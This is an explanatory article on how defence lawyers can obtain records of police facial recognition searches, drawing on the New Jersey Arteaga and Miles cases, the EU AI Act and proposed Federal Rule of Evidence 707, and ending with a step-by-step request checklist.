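A robbery case in West New York, New Jersey, produced a list of records that lawyers can start from. In November 2019, a man hit a shop employee with a pistol and took $8,950. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), detectives sent a frame from nearby security footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. The detectives instead sent all the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective chose another frame, ran a new search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the shop's manager then each picked his photograph from a set of six.

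### The thirteen items in *Arteaga*

Arteaga's lawyers asked the prosecution for thirteen items, which fall into seven groups:

| Group | What the lawyers asked for | What an expert can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The product's name, manufacturer, version and year (item 1) | Whether any published test covers this version |
| Error rates | False match and false non-match rates, the method behind them, and results in NIST's tests (items 4 and 5) | How often the system returns strangers, and whether the test pictures were like the probe |
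| Probe image | The original, every edited copy and a list of the edits (items 6 and 7) | Whether the face is clear enough to compare, and whether an operator added anything to it |
| Candidates | The matched photograph, its score and rank, the scale, and at least the first twenty candidates (items 8, 9 and 10) | Who else the system returned, and how close their scores were |
| Gallery | Its size, the source of its photographs, and the rules for keeping and removing them (item 11) | How many lookalikes to expect, and whether the culprit is likely to be in it |
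| Analyst | The analyst's report, notes, name and training (items 12 and 13) | Whether a trained person compared the faces, and why they rejected the other candidates |
| Inner workings | The source code, and the facial measurements the system uses (items 2 and 3) | Mistakes in the program |

An expert can't start evaluating a match without the product's name. Lerer cites NIST's finding that some vendors' error rates may be several orders of magnitude higher than those of the leading companies.

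Item 3 is out of date. It asks for the "nodal points" that the system measures on a face, and the court also described the software as measuring a face's peaks and valleys. As explained earlier, modern networks don't store measurements like these, so if a lawyer copies the thirteen items word for word, the vendor could truthfully reply to this one that it has no list of nodal points.

The prosecution handed over items 8 and 10, including the top ten candidates for each picture and a few handwritten notes. Many of the pictures had two sets of results, which suggested that New York had used two databases or two programs. The trial judge refused to order disclosure of the rest. She reasoned that the New York police were outside the prosecutor's control, and that the search had only supplied a photograph that resembled the robber.

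In June 2023, the appeal court reversed her decision and ordered the prosecution to hand over the other eleven items. New York police had run the search at New Jersey's request, so the court treated them as part of the prosecution team. The judges also pointed out that if the match was wrong, the photographs shown to the witnesses did not include the robber. But they refused to exclude the witnesses' identifications.

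Arteaga never got the records. According to Lerer, the prosecutor's office said it couldn't obtain them, and Arteaga pleaded guilty in return for a sentence close to the time he had already served. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) reports that he had told police he was visiting relatives in another state on the day of the robbery, but the one person outside the family who had seen him there died of COVID-19 before confirming it. His plea left open whether the match was right and what a court should do when the prosecution can't produce records it has been told to produce.

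### Two searches for one Instagram picture

Tybear Miles, the defendant in the murder case described earlier, asked for the same thirteen items. The police report on his case describes one search, which an officer ran through a face recognition service for drug task forces in New York and New Jersey. But the four pages the prosecution disclosed seem to record two searches. NEC's engine ranked Miles eighth of ten results. An engine from a company called Rank One put five pictures of him at the top of its ten results.

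At least one of these lists is misleading. NEC's software ranked other people above Miles, which is a mistake if he is the man in the Instagram photograph, and Rank One's software gave him the top five places, which is a mistake if he isn't.

The second list may be the stronger evidence, depending on how the software arranges its results. If it ranked every picture separately, all five pictures of Miles scored higher than anyone else's, which would be unlikely if he were only a lookalike. If it found the best-scoring person and then listed all of his pictures together, only one of them had to score highest. Lerer adds that a person with several pictures in a gallery has several chances to appear on the list. An expert would need to know the settings of both searches, whether they used the same gallery, and whether an operator edited the picture for one of them.

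It isn't clear who could supply this information. If the officer ran the search himself, as his report says, he may never have sent a request to the state police, which would explain why they had no record of one. Whoever runs the task forces' service may have the records instead.

The State of New Jersey (2026) told the court it had already disclosed the probe because the Instagram photograph appears at the top of each page of results. But an expert needs the file the officer uploaded to repeat the search reliably, since the small printed copy may be cropped or compressed.

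### Was the search relevant at all?

The prosecution's main argument was that the face search made no difference because police would have found Miles anyway. Signorelli (2025), in *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey*, pointed out that the informant had already given police the suspect's nickname, Instagram account, address and a description of his girlfriend's car. Miles's sister, his former girlfriend and a man who knew the neighbourhood later identified him in security footage, and none of them saw a picture from the face search. The prosecution also said it wouldn't use the search at trial.

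Miles's lawyer replied that police did use the search, whatever they might have done without it. Nobody had identified Miles as the gunman, and no camera had recorded the shooting. The defence wanted to show that the investigation was careless and had focused on Miles too early, and that the other candidates might lead to a different suspect.

The argument about other candidates is weaker for Miles than it was for Arteaga. Arteaga's probe showed the robber, so the other candidates were alternative suspects. Miles's probe was a photograph of a man known as "Fat Daddy", so the other candidates are only other people who might be "Fat Daddy". A sister's identification from security footage is good evidence that Miles was outside the grocery store about ninety minutes before the shooting, and a better error rate for the software would hardly change that.

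The argument about a careless investigation is more promising. On the night of the shooting, a bystander gave police a note saying the gunman's surname was Collins. The informant had also named a second man in the footage, "Parkz", and provided his Instagram account. The New Jersey Supreme Court noted that the record doesn't show whether police obtained a photograph of him. If the search logs show that police looked up only one of the two men, the defence can ask why. The prosecution can respond with footage that it says shows Miles arguing with the victim and later leaving with what appears to be a handgun.

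The prosecution's allies accepted that some disclosure was reasonable. The state's attorney general agreed that police should disclose which picture they searched with, what matches they got and the general context, because this information is easy to produce and likely to be useful. NJSACOP (2025), the state's association of police chiefs, focused on protecting source code and other trade secrets from disclosure unless a defendant shows a particular need for them. On the other side, the privacy and defence groups EPIC, EFF and NACDL (2025) argued that the defence needs records of the search itself because every search carries its own risk of error.

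### What the court ordered, and what it put off

In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that every defendant automatically gets all thirteen items. It ordered the prosecution to produce two kinds of information, and said that such basic information will be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases:

- What police used. This includes the product, its manufacturer and version, measures of its performance, and information about the database and the operator.
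- How police used it. This includes the original probe, any edited copies and the photographs that matched.

The item numbers the court gave as examples don't cover everything it described. The court lists items 1, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 13 but not item 6, the original probe, even though it says elsewhere that the prosecution must produce the probe. A lawyer who relies on the ruling should therefore quote the descriptions instead of the numbers.

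The court reversed the part of the order that covered source code and other trade secrets, but left Miles free to ask again. It applied a test from *State v. Pickett*, the 2021 decision about TrueAllele's DNA software mentioned earlier. Whoever wants to withhold the information must first show good cause, such as a genuine trade secret. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it, which a judge assesses by considering:

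1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
2. how specific the request is;
3. whether the court can protect the company's secrets, for example with an order limiting who may see them;
4. anything else that is particular to the case.

The trial judge in Miles's case hadn't considered either step. Arteaga had supported his request with a detailed statement from an expert, but there was no comparable evidence about the software used on Miles. His lawyer also told the court that he didn't know whether the source code would help.

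This test is difficult for defendants because they have to explain why they need something they haven't seen. The appeal court in *Arteaga* had recognised the problem. When the prosecution called the value of the records speculative, the judges replied that the defence could only speculate because nobody had let it see them. Ordering the basic records first is a reasonable solution, since an expert who knows the product and version can say what is still missing. But it is slow. Police ran the search in June 2021, and Miles was still in custody in December 2025, according to the cover of Lerer's brief.

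Trade secrecy is also a limited obstacle. Of the thirteen items, only the source code, the list of measurements and perhaps some unpublished test results are likely to contain a company's secrets. The probe, the edits, the candidate list and the analyst's notes belong to the police, not the vendor. Other people's privacy is a better reason for caution, because a candidate list contains the faces of people who probably have nothing to do with the crime, but a judge can restrict who sees the list.

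The ruling doesn't settle what happens if the records have disappeared. The court left the remedy to the trial judge, so the prosecution may still face no serious consequence, as in *Arteaga*. The decision also binds only New Jersey's courts and relies partly on the state's broad disclosure rules.

### What would the source code reveal?

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write. In a neural network, most of what matters is instead in the weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Suppose a very simple network takes two pixels and has one line of code:

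output = first weight × first pixel + second weight × second pixel

If the pixels are 0.6 and 0.2, weights of 1 and 0 give an output of 0.6, while weights of 0 and 1 give 0.2. An expert who has only the line of code can't tell which output the network will produce. Real face recognition networks have tens of millions of weights, and with random weights the same code would be useless for recognising anyone.

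An expert who also has the weights can run and test the network, but still can't read the reason for a match from the weights. The training photographs could show whether the network learned from very few faces like the defendant's. Arteaga's expert asked for information about those photographs and for error rates for the relevant group of people. The error rates are more useful because they show how often the system is wrong about such people, whatever the cause.

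Source code can still reveal mistakes in the ordinary software around the network. This software crops the face and turns raw scores into percentages, and it may also reject poor pictures or combine several pictures of one person. A hidden rule in any of these steps could change a result, as the undisclosed function in New York's DNA program did. In Miles's case, the code might show why his pictures fill half of one list, although checking the vendor's manual or running a test search could probably explain that faster.

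The thirteen items don't include a chance to repeat the search, which would be the most useful addition. With the same version of the software, an expert could check whether the original picture produces the same list, and whether the suspect stays near the top without the operator's edits. In *Arteaga*, an expert could have run both frames through both states' systems. If only one frame in one system returned Arteaga, the match would look much less secure. The vendor would not have to reveal its code, and the police could run the searches while the expert watches.

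A repeated search is imperfect because police add and delete photographs all the time. The defendant's arrest photograph may now be in the gallery, and a new search might return it even if the original search could not have. The expert needs to know which photographs were in the gallery on the date of the original search, or at least when police added each photograph of the defendant.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

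The EU's AI Act will require the makers and users of face search systems to create some of these records in advance, because it classes remote biometric identification as high-risk. This category covers systems that identify people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. It includes a police search using a frame from a security camera, but not one-to-one verification of a claimed identity.

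Under Article 13, the company that supplies a high-risk system must give its users (the Act calls them deployers) instructions they can understand. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances in which it may fail. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well it works on particular groups of people and what kind of input it needs. The instructions go to the police, so a suspect's lawyer must get them through national disclosure rules.

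Article 12 requires these systems to log when each use started and ended, which database the system checked, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Those records would have been enough to answer several of the questions in Miles's case. But the article doesn't expressly require the log to include the other candidates or their scores. Users need to keep the logs for only six months unless another law sets a different period, and Miles's lawyer asked for the records three years after the search.

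Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are the uses where a mistake can do the most harm. The Act's introductory text allows the system's operator to be one of the two people. A second check by someone who has already seen the score is weaker than the blind comparison described earlier.

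For searches of recorded footage, Article 26 also bars police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. They must document each use in the police file.

If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A suspect could learn, for example, that police arrested him because of a face search and a witness, but the article doesn't guarantee an explanation of why the network gave two faces a high score. EU and national law can also restrict this right, and police will probably rely on such restrictions during an investigation.

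Most of this is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed the requirements for this kind of high-risk system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on those rules' definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

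### Proposed Rule 707 and matches used as leads

In the United States, federal judges have spent three years considering a rule for AI evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires experts who rely on AI in court to show that it is reliable, but this requirement doesn't cover witnesses who aren't experts. In a summary published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

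Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the reliability standards for expert testimony even when no expert testifies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a face match presented by someone who only "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

The committee published a first draft for comment in August 2025. Many people objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports a concern that the term could cover ordinary location data and security footage. In May 2026, the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" but decided not to publish the new version yet.

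The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In its explanatory note, the committee says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability hasn't been established. But an expert could still establish it by describing how the system was trained and showing that it has a low error rate. The committee also tells judges to consider whether the tests resembled the case, what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the result, and whether the other side has access to the system. This position is close to that of the researchers who defend unexplained systems based on their test results, but it usefully adds records and access.

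Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. At expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026, speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI rulemaking project. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026), more than three years must pass before the rule can take effect, even if the committee revives it.

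The rule also wouldn't cover most face searches, because it applies only to evidence offered at trial. If police use a match to find a suspect and the prosecution then calls only the witnesses who picked him from a lineup, nobody has offered the match as evidence. The prosecution planned to do this in *Arteaga*. There was no lineup in Miles's case, but the prosecution also planned to keep the search out of the trial and rely on people who had recognised him in security footage. The rule wouldn't help when a judge is deciding whether to issue a warrant either, because the Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply to that decision. For matches used as leads, the defence has to rely on disclosure.

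A defence lawyer who uses the records to attack the search in front of a jury must reveal that a computer picked out their client, which the jurors might otherwise never hear. If the records show only minor flaws, it may be wiser to use them before trial, to challenge the warrant or find another suspect.

### What to ask for, in order

A lawyer should start with records that only the police have and might delete, and leave the vendor's secrets until last. For a face search, a sensible order is:

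1. **Preservation.** Write to every agency involved, and to the vendor if it hosts the system, asking them to keep the search logs, uploaded pictures, results and original footage. Do this before arguing about who is entitled to see them.
2. **A list of every search.** Ask for the date, operator and agency of each one, including searches that found nothing and searches for other suspects. A vague phrase such as "investigative tools" in a police report is a good reason to ask whether face recognition was involved.
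3. **The pictures.** Ask for the original footage, the exact file that the operator uploaded and every edited copy. With these and the candidate's photograph, an independent examiner can compare the faces even if nothing else arrives.
4. **The complete results of each search.** These should include every candidate, rank and score in electronic form. If the list is long, police can hide the names of the other people at first.
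5. **The human review.** Ask who chose the candidate, what training they had, what they knew about the case, and what they wrote to the investigators. Emails may show that an analyst's "possible lead" became a "positive match" in someone else's report.
6. **The product and its settings.** Ask for the version, the score scale, the threshold, the maximum number of candidates and any rule for grouping pictures of the same person.
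7. **The gallery on the day of the search.** Ask for its size, the source of its pictures, and how many showed the client.
8. **Test results.** Ask for error rates at the same settings on similar pictures, including any tests by the agency itself. If the agency has never tested the system on pictures like the probe, ask it to confirm that in writing.
9. **A repeat of the search.** An expert should be able to choose the pictures and watch, with the same software version if it still exists.
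10. **Source code, weights and training data.** Ask for these only if an expert can name a question that the other records leave open. The expert's statement should explain which parts are needed and how the court can keep them confidential, because a judge applying *Pickett* will look for both.

Much of the list also works for a voice comparison or a DNA mixture. For a voice, the lawyer should ask for the original recordings and the test recordings instead of the gallery. For DNA, the laboratory's raw data takes the place of the probe, and source code belongs higher on the list because more of the method is in the code.

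If an agency says a record doesn't exist, the lawyer should ask who looked for it and where, then ask the judge for a specific remedy. That could be an order barring any mention of the match, a warning to the jury about the missing records, or permission to question the officer about them.
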